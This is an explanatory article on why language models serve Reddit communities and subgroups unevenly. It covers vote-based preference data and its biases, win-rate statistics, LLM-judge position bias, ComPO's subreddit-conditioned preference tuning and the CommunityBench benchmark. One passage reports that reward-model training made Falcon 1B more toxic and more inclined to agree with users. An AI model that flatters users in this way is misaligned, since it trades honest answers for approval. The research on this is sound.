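# Uneven language model performance across online communities and user subgroups

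## What is measured when a model is judged for a community

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions from very different groups of people. Researchers usually compare these models by collecting many judgments about which of two answers is better and counting how often each model wins overall. A model can have the highest overall win rate and still answer badly for people in a particular forum, age group or profession.

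Reddit is a discussion site made up of thousands of topic forums called subreddits. Someone who wants to know why the Western Roman Empire fell could ask in r/History or in r/AskHistorians. *COMPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024), an experiment on tailoring models to subreddits, uses this pair as an example. The two forums get similar questions, but only in r/AskHistorians do people expect detailed academic answers with cited sources. *I run the world's largest historical outreach project* (Gilbert, 2020) lists that forum's rules, which call for original, in-depth and comprehensive answers and forbid jokes and anecdotes. Writers must give sources if a reader asks (Wikipedia does not count), and many add them unasked. A friendly two-paragraph answer that names a few causes would be good enough for r/History, but a volunteer moderator in r/AskHistorians would probably delete it, even if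 every statement in it were true.

The same question can call for different kinds of answer in different communities. Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, give the example of a question about weight loss, which calls for one kind of answer in a medical advice forum, another in a peer support group and a third in an academic discussion, although the facts stay the same.

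### Norms, preferences and accuracy

A community here is a set of people who take part in an online space with its own habits of approval and moderation. A subgroup is a set of users within a larger population who share a trait such as age, education, first language or politics. Three things can go wrong for these people, and each needs to be measured separately.

An answer may not fit the community's norms, its shared expectations about what counts as an acceptable or good contribution. It may fit those norms but not be the answer members of a given subgroup would choose. Or it may be false, and the model's answers may be false more often for one subgroup than for another.

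A model can do well on any combination of accuracy, user preference and community norms and poorly on the rest. A model that writes eight paragraphs on Rome with invented footnotes matches the look of r/AskHistorians but fails on accuracy. A fifteen-year-old subscriber may prefer a short answer that the moderators would delete. A model could make more mistakes for people who write in their second language and still get ratings from them as high as everyone else's, because someone who has to ask a question often cannot tell whether the answer is right. Testing accuracy therefore requires an answer key, testing preference requires choices made by members of the subgroup, and testing fit with norms requires people who know the forum or a record of how it reacts.

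Studies do not always measure only one thing. Kumar and colleagues told their human raters to treat factual errors as minor and self-contradiction as a significant flaw. This instruction is sensible for predicting what a subreddit will approve of, but the resulting human ratings cannot show which model is more accurate.

Communities and subgroups also overlap. When the moderators of r/AskHistorians surveyed their subscribers in 2016, 81% of the 3,893 respondents were male, their average age was 27, and only 20% had or were pursuing a degree in history. An answer that suits that community as a whole therefore suits mostly young men without historical training. The questions readers ask also reflect this. Moderators with expertise in African history or women's dress told Gilbert in interviews that readers seldom asked about their fields, or asked from an angle that did not interest them.

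### Members, stand-ins and votes

A forum's own members provide the most direct evidence, but they are hard to recruit. Kumar and colleagues could not find enough of them and looked for close matches instead. For r/AskWomen these were women who used Reddit, and for r/Conservative they were self-described conservatives. Of these raters, 58% visited the forum at least occasionally and 13% visited daily. The rest first browsed it for five to ten minutes, paying attention to vote counts. The raters then predicted which of two answers would get more upvotes, and were advised to imagine a typical member if they were unsure. Their ratings are therefore informed guesses about what most members prefer and don't reflect members with unusual tastes.

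Votes are far cheaper. Reddit users can vote any comment up or down, and its score is one plus the upvotes minus the downvotes. Kawin Ethayarajh and three colleagues at Stanford used these scores to build the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, about 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits, for training and testing models that predict which answer people will like. Their rule is short. Of two comments under the same post, A counts as preferred to B if

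A was posted later than B, and A has the higher score.

The time condition accounts for differences in exposure. Suppose comment B is posted at nine in the morning and has 40 points by evening, while comment A is posted at noon and has 60. A had three fewer hours to collect votes and still overtook B, so readers probably liked it more. If A had been posted first, its lead could have come from the head start alone, so the rule would discard the pair. Kumar and colleagues used the same rule for their dataset.

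The drawback is a lopsided sample. An early comment can only be preferred over comments posted even earlier, so an excellent first answer appears in the data mostly as the less preferred comment or not at all. The Stanford group also excluded comments by moderators, comments by the person who had asked, and comments scoring below 2, and it collected posts starting with the highest-scoring ones in each subreddit.

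What remains still carries information. A fairly small language model, FLAN-T5-XL, learned from these pairs to pick the preferred comment 72 to 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Accuracy ranged from 65 to 80% across subreddits. A model trained on the cooking forum did poorly on the car-repair forum. Some of that is surely due to a lack of knowledge about cars, but it fits the idea that what people approve of depends partly on the community.

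The time rule does not remove the bandwagon effect, in which people vote for what others have already voted for. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik et al., 2013) measured this effect in a five-month experiment that, according to MIT News, randomly altered the ratings of 101,281 comments on a news site that works much like Reddit. A fake positive rating made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised the final rating by 25% on average. Fake negative ratings had no such lasting effect, because other users corrected them.

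In *Is sorting method considered during data collection?*, rayhou (2023) raised the related problem that Reddit displays high-scoring comments at the top. A member of the Stanford group conceded part of this, but replied that a later comment that ends up ahead must have overcome the bias at some point, so the direction of the preference is sound. However, early voters decide which comment then benefits from the bias, and their opinions count for more than those of later voters.

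### What votes leave out

Those early voters are few. In the questionnaire for *GuessTheKarma* (2018), a game that tested Reddit's ratings, 63.4% of 2,162 respondents said they vote on posts, but only 12.9% said they vote in the queue of new posts, where posts have no reputation yet. Voting may be rarer than these answers suggest. *Consumers and Curators* (Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger, 2017) logged a year of activity by 309 volunteers and found that about half of them voted in fewer than 1% of their interactions. The volunteers also rated 73% of the posts they voted on without opening the post or its comments. Votes on comments probably reflect more reading, because Reddit shows comments in full but posts as headlines. The volunteers were also about four times as likely to interact with the top post as with the tenth.

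Most people in most online communities never post, and who stays silent is related to whether they think others share their views. Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, surveyed members of twelve political subreddits and obtained 439 responses about contentious topics that members considered fit for discussion. People who believed they held the minority view stayed silent 72.1% of the time. They were half as likely to post as people who believed they were in the majority, and participants were also less likely to upvote posts expressing minority views. In r/politics, 74.4% of the shared links leaned liberal, compared with 58.6% of the active members. A model that learned from what gets posted and upvoted there would represent the community as more uniform than it is.

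Reddit's public data hide disagreement in another way. *CommunityBench* (2026), a test of how well models fit communities, notes that researchers can see only a comment's net score. A comment with 10 upvotes and 5 downvotes has the same net score as one with 100 and 95, though 67% of voters approved of the first and 51% of the second.

Deleted comments also matter, most of all in the forums with the most distinctive norms. Gilbert followed one of the most popular threads in the history of r/AskHistorians, a question with 15,023 upvotes. Moderators removed most of the responses. The two top-level comments that stayed visible, a summary of the rules and one answer, were both by moderators. Since the Stanford rule excludes comments by moderators, a thread like this yields no pairs. If moderators delete unsourced answers before many people see them, voters can only choose among answers that already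 meet the standard. The votes then reflect little of the demand for sources that sets r/AskHistorians apart from r/History.

For these reasons Gerard and Volkova, who also train models on what communities accept, warn against reading acceptance as endorsement. Acceptance reflects the people most able or willing to take part. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) similarly warn against reading prominence as consensus. They asked Reddit Answers, Reddit's AI search tool, 10,000 questions three times each and found that it strongly favoured top-level comments that were already visible and tended to omit first-person accounts.

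### Win rates and Bradley-Terry scores

Most studies collect verdicts, whatever their source, as pairwise comparisons, in which a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. The win rate of model X over model Y is the share of comparisons that X wins. Researchers usually count a tie as half a win or drop it, and this choice can change the win rate by several points when ties are common.

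A win rate from a sample carries sampling error. For a true rate p and n independent comparisons, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

When a model's win rate is near 50%, the 95% margin of error is roughly 10 points either way with 100 comparisons and 3 points with 1,000. Reducing it to one point takes about 9,600. These figures assume that the comparisons are independent. If three people judge the same 30 answer pairs, their 90 verdicts provide less information than verdicts on 90 separate pairs would.

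Splitting the data by community quickly reduces precision. Kumar and colleagues' dataset has 274 test questions from r/AskHistorians and 199 from r/History. A win rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 6 points in the larger set and 7 in the smaller. Unevenness is the difference between two such rates, and their errors combine to give a margin of about 9 points. So a model that scores 58% in one forum and 52% in the other has not been shown to do better in either.

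With more than two models, plain averages of win rates become misleading, since a model that happened to face weak opponents looks strong. The usual remedy is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every system one positive number, its strength. If X has strength x and Y has strength y, then

P(X beats Y) = x / (x + y).

If X has strength 3 and its opponent has strength 1, X should win 75% of the time. If a third system Z has strength 0.5, the formula predicts that X beats Z in 86% of comparisons, even if no one has compared the two. A computer finds the strengths that make the observed results most probable.

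Chatbot Arena, a public site, ranks models by visitors' votes between two anonymous models. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) write in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that this method assumes the comparisons are an unbiased sample, the conditions of judgment stay constant, and a chain of comparisons connects every model to every other. They also tested how noisy the scores are by submitting the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. On the Arena's scale, where 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one, that gap predicts that the higher-scoring copy would win only 52% of the time.

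### How an LLM judge works

Human raters are slow and expensive, so many studies use another language model, called an LLM judge, to evaluate answers. In a typical prompt, Kumar and colleagues gave GPT-4 the name of the subreddit, the question and the two answers under neutral labels, and asked which answer would get more upvotes in that subreddit. GPT-4 had to reply with only a label.

Two details of this prompt affect what it measures. It included no rules or examples from the forum, so GPT-4 had to rely on what it had learned about the subreddit in training, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that its verdicts may be less accurate for less popular subreddits. The closing lines also told it to weigh the "quality and relevance" of the answers, so a general idea of a good answer can influence its verdicts alongside the question about upvotes. A separate literature studies the further problem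 of whether a judge reproduces some groups' views better than others'.

Kumar and colleagues shuffled the order of the answers because LLM judges often favour an answer because of its position. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured this bias in *Who Judges Matters*. For 194 prompts, they compared answers from four families of openly available models in all six pairings. A judge from each family assessed every pair in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. The judges chose the first answer 77.8% of the time. Reversing the order reversed the verdict in 55.4% of cases, ranging from 42.1% for the Qwen judge to 78.8% for the Gemma judge.

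Random error cannot explain a disagreement rate above 50%. If a judge picks one answer with probability p each time, regardless of order, two verdicts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 50%. The judges were models of the 2024 generation, and newer or proprietary ones may be more consistent. Awuni and colleagues also found that support for an answer was 6.7 points higher when the judge and the model that wrote the answer came from the same family.

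Shuffling the order stops position bias from favouring either model, but it does not restore the lost information. Suppose a judge decides by position in half of all comparisons and otherwise prefers X 70% of the time. With shuffled order, X wins 60%, so its lead over an even split falls from 20 percentage points to 10. This could create false differences between communities. If a judge decides by position more often for small forums it knows little about, win rates there will drift towards 50% whatever the members think. Awuni and colleagues recommend judging each pair in both orders and reporting the reversal rate, which makes the problem visible. They count a reversed pair as a tie.

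To show that a judge can stand in for people, researchers report agreement. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two raters give the same label. It flatters raters when one label dominates: two people who each pick X 90% of the time without reading anything will agree on 82% of items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With observed agreement o and the agreement c expected by chance,

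κ = (o − c) / (1 − c).

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, two human raters chose the same label (A, B or tie) for 66.5% of 400 pairs. Their kappa was 0.482, which implies chance agreement of about 35%. Fleiss's kappa extends the measure to more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, also handles missing ratings and can count some disagreements as worse than others, such as 1 star versus 5 stars.

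In Kumar and colleagues' study, human raters reached an average Fleiss's kappa of 0.36, with 0.58 for r/History and 0.35 for r/AskHistorians. The average is somewhat inflated, because where more than three people had rated a batch, the researchers kept the three who agreed most. The raters' majority verdict matched GPT-4's on 69.8% of items. If ties were rare and the two models won about equally often, chance alone would have produced a match on half the items, so agreement corrected for chance is about 0.4. Low agreement may mean that the raters were careless, that the task was hard, or that members of the forum disagree among themselves, in which case no single verdict is right. High agreement is also ambiguous, because outsiders who share a stereotype of conservatives will agree with one another, and perhaps with the judge, about what conservatives like.

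### How the mix of communities decides a ranking

Even with flawless verdicts, an overall win rate depends on who is in the sample. Suppose model X beats model Y in 70% of comparisons in community A and in 40% in community B. The overall rate is the average of the two, weighted by each community's share of the comparisons:

| Share of comparisons from A | Share from B | X's overall win rate |
|---|---|---|
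| 70% | 30% | 61% |
| 50% | 50% | 55% |
| 33% | 67% | 50% |
| 20% | 80% | 46% |

X is the better model when 70% of the sample comes from A, and Y is better when 20% does, even though no one in either community has changed their mind.

A larger sample does not help. With 1,000 comparisons the margin of error is about 3 points, so one team could report 61% for X and another 46%. Both results would be clearly different from 50%, and they would contradict each other even if neither team had made a mistake. The Bradley-Terry model does not help either, because it gives X and Y a single strength each. It puts X's strength at 1.56 times Y's when fitted to the first sample and 0.85 times when fitted to the last, while the true ratios are 2.33 in A and 0.67 in B. The same arithmetic applies to subgroups, and in human panels, rankings have shifted with the age of the raters.

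Researchers can publish the win rate for each community, or weight the communities to match a named population. Equal weights are no more neutral than others, because they would put X ahead here with 55% and would count a forum of 5,000 people as much as one of five million.

The mix of prompts on public leaderboards changes without anyone choosing it. Singh and colleagues found that the share of English prompts on Chatbot Arena fell from over 80% in April 2023 to nearly 50% by January 2025. They then simulated four models on two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind and 20% of the time on the second, and the tasks shifted from mostly the first kind to mostly the second over 2,000 comparisons. When they removed D halfway through, as happens to retired models on the Arena, the four models finished in a different order than when D stayed in, and D ranked lower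 than its results on the newer tasks would have placed it.

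## ComPO, a model trained on the name of the subreddit

Chatbot developers commonly use preference tuning, in which they train a model to favour answers that people preferred over others. They pool many people's preferences, so the model learns what suits the group as a whole. Kumar and colleagues also told the model which subreddit each preference came from. They adapted the idea from recommender systems, which predict what a particular customer will like, but used subreddits instead of individuals because data on individuals would have been hard to collect and a risk to privacy. Their method, ComPO (community preference optimization), puts the subreddit's name before the question.

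ComPO is an early version of a design that later studies have varied. Kumar and colleagues released the work in 2024 and published it in April 2025. They built ComPO on Llama 2 7B, a small open model that is now several generations old.

### A dataset of diverging forums

The researchers hand-picked 187 subreddits across five themes, looking for forums that get similar questions but reward different answers. In finance, for example, r/personalfinance gives general advice to people on middle incomes, while r/financialindependence is for people who want to retire early. They paired top-level comments using the same upvote rule as the Stanford dataset, and kept a pair only if the preferred comment had at least twice the score of the other. The dataset, ComPRed, has about 1.37 million training pairs. The Allen Institute for AI offers it for public download as *compred*.

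Two of the filters remove some of the differences between forums. The researchers dropped comments containing web links, which in r/AskHistorians excludes answers that link to their sources. They also dropped pairs in which one comment had more than five times as many sentences as the other, so the training data rarely includes pairs in which an essay was preferred to a one-line joke.

The data also contain no direct disagreements between communities, because each pair of answers comes from one thread in one subreddit. Kumar and colleagues illustrate their idea with two forums that prefer opposite answers to the same question about immigration, but the model has to use votes on different questions and answers to learn how forums differ.

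### Direct preference optimization

Training has two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to produce the preferred comment when given the subreddit's name and the question. The second stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), also uses the less preferred comment.

Before DPO, learning from preferences usually required a second model. Developers trained a reward model to score answers, then adjusted the language model by reinforcement learning until its answers scored well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the language model's own probabilities can serve as the score. Let p be the probability of an answer under the model in training, and p₀ its probability under a frozen copy, saved after the first stage. DPO gives the answer the strength

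(p / p₀)^β

and puts the strengths of both answers into the Bradley-Terry formula. Training adjusts the model to raise the resulting probability that the preferred answer beats the other.

Suppose the model has become three times as likely as the frozen copy to write the preferred comment, and half as likely to write the other. With β at 0.1, the value used for ComPO, the strengths are 1.12 and 0.93, and the preferred comment has a 54.5% chance of winning. Training changes the model most on pairs it still ranks the wrong way round. A higher β keeps the model closer to the frozen copy, because a smaller change in the probabilities is enough to give the preferred comment a high chance of winning.

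ComPO keeps this procedure but adds the subreddit's name in both stages. The researchers trained a separate model for each theme. They also trained three versions for comparison: fine-tuning only without names, fine-tuning only with names, and both stages without names. The last version, plain DPO, is the most important comparison because its training differs from ComPO's only in the missing names.

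### GPT-4's verdicts

GPT-4 compared the models' answers by predicting which would get more upvotes in the subreddit.

| Theme | Subreddits | Training pairs | Test questions | ComPO's win rate over plain DPO | Win rate of a random name over the right name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 11 | 232,306 | 2,780 | 56.7% | 47.8% |
| Science | 71 | 160,854 | 3,013 | 55.6% | 44.2% |
| History | 5 | 28,645 | 591 | 62.3% | 43.8% |
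| Politics | 63 | 242,485 | 2,937 | 59.7% | 41.2% |
| Gender and sexuality | 37 | 706,981 | 9,158 | 55.0% | 46.1% |

ComPO beat plain DPO in every theme, by more than sampling error can explain. The margin was about 4 points in the history theme and 2 points or less in the others. Adding subreddit names helped much less without preference tuning. The model fine-tuned with names beat the one fine-tuned without them in 55.2% of comparisons in the history theme, but in only 49.6 to 52.2% in the other themes.

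However, ComPO's lead over plain DPO is larger than the two models' results against the others suggest. In politics, ComPO beat the version fine-tuned without names 59.9% of the time, and plain DPO beat that same version 58.2% of the time. These rates are close, so the two models should be about equal, and the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that ComPO would beat plain DPO 51.8% of the time. It won 59.7%. In the other themes, the formula predicts at most 52%, but ComPO won at least 55%. Perhaps GPT-4 goes by general quality when one answer is clearly worse and considers the community only when the answers are otherwise close, in which case the name would have a real but secondary effect.

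The subreddit's name also seems to help only slightly in predicting real votes. In a preliminary experiment, Kumar and colleagues trained reward models to pick the higher-voted of two real comments. Adding the subreddit's name raised accuracy by 0.1 points in science and by 1.2 points in gender, the largest gain. Both comments came from people who took part in the subreddit, so both probably suited it already and the name added little information.

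GPT-4 also probably can't predict votes well. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025), which shares two researchers with ComPO, gave the newer GPT-4o the same kind of prompt and pairs of real comments from 45 subreddits. GPT-4o picked the comment with more votes only 57.9% of the time, compared with 80.9% for a small reward model trained on Reddit votes. The reward model lost this advantage on comments from January 2023, just after its training data ended, when its accuracy fell to 56.2%. Still, given GPT-4o's low score, ComPO's win rates are better evidence of what GPT-4 predicts each forum will prefer than of how members would vote. Nobody can repeat the original judging exactly, because OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 26 March 2026 as the shutdown date for that version of GPT-4.

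### The wrong name as a control

ComPO and plain DPO come from separate training runs, so they could differ for reasons unrelated to the subreddit. To rule this out, the researchers ran the finished ComPO model on the same test questions, but replaced each subreddit's name with a random one from the same theme. GPT-4 then compared these answers with the ones ComPO gave under the right name. If the name had no effect, or if any name helped equally, each side would win about half the time. The answers written under a random name won only 41 to 48% of the time, and since nothing else had changed, the right name must have made the difference.

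The loss was largest in politics, where a random draw can replace r/Conservative with r/socialism. It was smallest in finance, where r/investing might become r/Bogleheads, another investing forum. The control doesn't show whether a wrong name is worse than no name, because GPT-4 did not compare the answers produced with wrong names to plain DPO's. GPT-4 also had the right name when it judged, so ComPO may have learned the same stereotypes of each forum as GPT-4, which members might not recognise.

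### What human raters preferred

Human raters compared ComPO with plain DPO in eight subreddits, two each from finance, history, politics and gender. The comparison left out science because judging those answers would have required experts. Three people judged each of about 30 questions per subreddit, for 717 annotations in total. They preferred ComPO's answer in 46.5% of cases and plain DPO's in 37.1%, and called the rest ties. Most of the raters were not regular members of the subreddits but judged in their place.

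The margin of error on this 9.4-point lead would be about 7 points if all 717 annotations were independent, and about 12 if the three verdicts on each question carried no more information than one. The raters agreed only partly (kappa 0.36), so the true margin lies between the two. The lead is probably real, but a larger study could find a much smaller one.

Some of ComPO's lead over plain DPO may come from producing fewer unreadable answers, which has nothing to do with communities. Plain DPO had 18.8% of its answers marked as gibberish or repetitive by at least one rater, compared with 14.2% for ComPO. If raters always chose the readable answer, this difference alone would produce about half of ComPO's lead.

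The most striking result came from r/Conservative, where raters preferred ComPO 50.6% to 27.6%. Kumar and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that language models tend to lean liberal, so a conservative forum has more to gain from being named. But the comparison used only 29 questions, so the margin of error on that 23-point lead is between 18 and 31 points.

One of those questions asked for a news source that is right about 90% of the time. Plain DPO recommended CNN, the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and the BBC, among others. ComPO named *Reason*, *National Review*, Bloomberg and Fox News, and all three raters thought the forum would prefer that answer. The question was about accuracy, but the raters were predicting upvotes, and nobody checked which list was more reliable. The subreddit's name can change the opinions in an answer as well as its tone. In r/AskaLiberal, plain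 DPO defended racial profiling at airports as pragmatic, while ComPO objected to searches based on race.

The raters and GPT-4 agreed 69.8% of the time overall, but they differed on where the subreddit name helps. GPT-4 gave ComPO its highest win rate on the history subreddits, where the human results were mixed. It gave ComPO its lowest on the gender subreddits, yet raters favoured ComPO by 51.1% to 36.7% in r/AskWomen. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the history dataset and the model were too small. That could explain why people saw little improvement, but not why GPT-4 favoured ComPO so often. Careless rating probably doesn't explain the human results in r/History, because raters agreed with one another more there than in any other subreddit.

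### When the question already reveals the forum

Kumar and colleagues suspected that one reason ComPO does not win more often is that even a model that isn't told the subreddit can infer it from the question and adjust its answer. For example, a question about tracing a great-grandmother through parish records probably comes from r/genealogy. To test this, they trained a classifier to guess the subreddit from the question alone and scored it by F1, which is high only if the classifier finds most of a forum's questions and is usually right when it names that forum. F1 was 98 out of 100 for r/genealogy, 68 for r/AskHistorians and 31 for r/Conservative, whose questions could easily have come from other political forums.

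They then used logistic regression to relate GPT-4's verdict on each question to the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave the true subreddit. The coefficient was −0.0234 (p = 0.004), which means ComPO won less often when the subreddit was easier to guess. The effect is small, so most of ComPO's losses must have other causes. If ComPO won 55% of comparisons when the classifier gave the true subreddit a probability of 99%, the coefficient would imply a win rate of about 57.6% when that probability was 1%.

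Based on this finding, the researchers suggest sending questions that reveal their forum to a larger general model and keeping the small specialised model for ambiguous questions.

### One preference per community

ComPO assumes that each community has a single preference, because Reddit does not publish individual votes. A conservative who dislikes Fox News gets the same answer as everyone else in r/Conservative. Kumar and colleagues warn that models trained this way could pick up a community's stereotypes, reinforce echo chambers and alienate members who disagree with the majority. They recommend combining the method with answers that present several views, and with controls that let users see and change how a model adapts to them.

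Small forums are a further problem because the model has very little data from which to learn what their names imply. ComPRed has 113,874 training pairs from r/childfree but only 53 from r/transsupport. GPT-4's judgments may also be less accurate for small forums. Gerard and Volkova tune models without preference labels, so they don't need votes.

Giving a model a subreddit's name can also make its writing recognisable without making it more lifelike. In *RedditPersona*, Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model on Reddit replies and named the subreddit in its system prompt. A classifier did 2.6 times as well as chance at identifying which of ten subreddits the model's text was imitating. Compared with four other ways of grouping users, such as by who replied to whom, grouping by subreddit produced the most recognisable text, but also the text least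 similar to real comments on the paper's main similarity measure. The model may have been exaggerating each subreddit's habits.

Adding the subreddit name to a reward model can also backfire. Scott and Roberts (2026), in *KARMA*, trained reward models to predict whether a Reddit comment would score well relative to the comment it replied to. Including the subreddit and the time of posting improved the predictions by 3 to 4%. But Falcon 1B, a small language model, became more toxic and more inclined to agree with users after training with this reward model. Training with the reward model that lacked this information reduced both tendencies. Scott and Roberts think the better predictor had learned more about which forums and hours bring high scores, and less about what makes a good reply. ComPO is less prone to this problem because the two comments in a pair always come from the same subreddit,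 so the name alone cannot favour either.

Another of Scott and Roberts's results bears more directly on ComPO, whose evaluation did not measure accuracy. They used the reward model without subreddit names to train six language models on ordinary chat prompts. All six then did worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

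## CommunityBench, a test across 6,919 subreddits

Kumar and colleagues trained ComPO for 187 hand-picked subreddits. Reddit has many thousands more, and most people who ask a chatbot for help with a post in one of them will use a model that nobody has adapted to it. Jiayu Lin and Zhongyu Wei of Fudan University built *CommunityBench* to test how well such models do when given a short description of the community. The benchmark, released in January 2026, has 12,149 test items from 6,919 subreddits. The threads date from December 2020 to September 2025.

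*CommunityBench* has fewer than two items per subreddit. Its dataset card lists equal numbers of items for its four tasks, so each task has about 3,000, or less than one for every two subreddits. The results can therefore show how a model does on small subreddits as a group, but not on an individual subreddit such as r/knitting.

### Profiles and options

Each item contains a question from Reddit and at least one community profile, and most also contain about four real comments as options. GPT-4o wrote the profiles by summarising a subreddit's 50 most upvoted posts into statements about shared values and outlook, and a thread's top 20 comments into a description of their style, stances and ways of interacting. The prompts asked for brief, abstract text. One version required exactly three points of at most 15 words each, without quotations or examples. A profile that short can convey that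 a forum is sarcastic and distrusts authority, but not specifics such as which jokes its members are tired of.

Lin and Wei do not say whether they kept the tested thread out of the profile. If they left it in, the profile partly summarises the comments the model has to choose among, and the scores are too high.

They chose the options for contrast. After removing near-duplicates, they looked for comments close in meaning to the question but far from the comments already selected. They then drew comments with low, middle and high scores and different emotional tones, and threw out any set containing identical scores. This should make the preferred comment easier to find than in a random draw. But all the options in an item come from one thread, so, as in ComPO's training data, no item includes two communities disagreeing about the same answers.

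### Estimating vote shares

Lin and Wei needed vote counts to know which option a community preferred and by how much. Reddit used to display upvotes and downvotes separately, although it altered the visible totals to deter spam. The Daily Dot's *Why Reddit users hate the site's new voting system* describes how Reddit then replaced these totals with the percentage of voters who liked a post. For comments, researchers get only the net score.

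Lin and Wei estimate the rest. Let r be the share of upvotes among all votes on the post. From r and a comment's net score they infer its upvotes U and downvotes D, and then calculate a smoothed upvote share:

(r × k + U) / (k + U + D).

The constant k works like k extra votes, split in the same proportion as the votes on the post. It keeps a comment with only three votes from getting an extreme estimate. Lin and Wei do not give its value. The numerator is the comment's smoothed number of upvotes, which they divide by the total for all options in the set to get that option's share of the community's preference.

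Suppose 80% of the votes on a post are upvotes and k is 10. The paper does not spell out how to infer U and D, but the simplest way is to assume that each comment also got 80% upvotes. Four comments would then come out as follows:

| Net score | Upvotes | Downvotes | Smoothed upvotes | Share of preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | 20 | 88 | 54% |
| 24 | 32 | 8 | 40 | 24% |
| 12 | 16 | 4 | 24 | 15% |
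| 3 | 4 | 1 | 12 | 7% |

Without smoothing, the shares would be 61%, 24%, 12% and 3%.

If this is how the method works, the smoothed upvote share is 80% for all four comments, so it doesn't show which of them divided readers. Even with a different way of inferring the votes, two comments under the same post with the same net score get the same estimate, whether they were widely liked or divisive. This is the problem Lin and Wei wanted to solve. Their "preference distribution" is close to a ranking by net score, shifted somewhat towards an equal split.

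Net scores also depend on how many people saw a comment, and *CommunityBench* describes no time condition like the Stanford dataset's. *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (2024), a study of mental health peer support forums, found that most measures of comment quality stayed level after the first hour, while early comments were more likely to collect upvotes just because more people saw them. In some *CommunityBench* items, the "preferred" comment probably scored higher only because it was posted earlier, and someone who knew the community perfectly would get the item wrong. Lin and Wei did not test people on these items, so the highest score a knowledgeable member could reach is unknown.

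### Results for 17 models

In the first task, the model picks the option that the community preferred. In the second, it predicts how the community's preference divides among the options. In the third, it sees a question, the comments and their preference shares, and picks the matching community from several profiles. In the fourth, it writes a reply in the community's manner, and three LLM judges compare different models' replies in pairs. Their verdicts determine each model's Bradley-Terry rating.

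Here are ten of the 17 models. The second column of figures shows how often the model gave the largest share to the real favourite.

| Model | Preferred option | Favourite in predicted spread | Identifying the community | Writing rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.3% | 33.5% | 82.3% | 206 |
| GPT-4o | 38.6% | 32.3% | 84.3% | 256 |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.1% | 25.2% | 48.5% | 272 |
| Grok-4 | 37.3% | 34.5% | 82.2% | 479 |
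| Qwen3-32B | 37.0% | 33.1% | 60.9% | 238 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 36.8% | 33.4% | 69.0% | −149 |
| GLM-4-32B | 36.5% | 28.9% | 67.2% | 233 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.2% | 30.4% | 77.0% | −55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.5% | 9.6% | 29.2% | 812 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.6% | 26.1% | 47.4% | −166 |

Random guessing would find the preferred option about 25% of the time, and the best model found it 40% of the time. Predicting the whole spread of preferences was harder still. The best model scored only 0.17 on Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. That score corresponds to ordering about 58% of pairs of options correctly.

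Lin and Wei write that accuracy on preferred options rises steadily with model size. Their table supports this for Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and GLM-4, but not for Qwen3, where the model with 14 billion parameters beats the one with 32 billion. Qwen3-14B also beats Qwen2.5-72B and both of the 70-billion-parameter Llama models. With 3,000 items, each score has a margin of error of nearly 2 points, so chance could explain both the reversal within Qwen3 and the gain within Qwen2.5, where a tenfold increase in size added 1.5 points. Size seems to help a little, and differences between model families matter at least as much.

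The low scores could be out of date, since all 17 models date from 2024 or 2025, or partly an artefact of the noisy answer key. A later benchmark with better labels, *PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026), makes both less likely. It uses moderators' decisions from 1,989 subreddits instead of votes. A model sees a comment, the discussion around it and the subreddit's rules, and has to name the rule the comment breaks, if any. Three annotators checked 100 of the labels and found 96 correct. Half the comments break no rule, so always answering "no rules broken" scores 50%. GPT-5.2, which is newer than any model Lin and Wei tested, scored about 58%. It reached 69% on civility rules, which are similar everywhere, but only 47% on rules about evidence and 43% on rules against low-effort comments. *VASTU* (2026) found that models also have trouble predicting whether a community values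 a single comment.

### Recognising a preference and imitating a style

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, was far ahead in writing. If the ratings use the same scale as Chatbot Arena's, it would beat second-placed Grok-4 in 87% of comparisons. But it was fourth from the bottom at picking the preferred option and last at identifying communities. Taken at face value, these results show that a model can write convincingly in a community's style without being able to tell what the community likes.

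However, R1's low scores may have a technical cause. Lin and Wei limited every model's output to 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, and R1 may often have reached the limit before giving an answer. Its odd results on the second task fit this explanation. It named the favourite in only 9.6% of cases, well below chance, and its tau was almost exactly zero, yet its predicted shares were closer to the real ones than any other model's. Entering equal shares for every option wherever an answer was missing could produce this combination, because real preferences were fairly evenly spread. Qwen3-8B, which can also reason at length, named the favourite in 13% of cases, again below chance.

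Lin and Wei instead see a trade-off between deep reasoning and rigid classification tasks. *PluRule* offers some support, as the reasoning versions of three Qwen models did worse than the ordinary versions. R1 also finished its replies in the writing task, although that task probably needs less deliberation.

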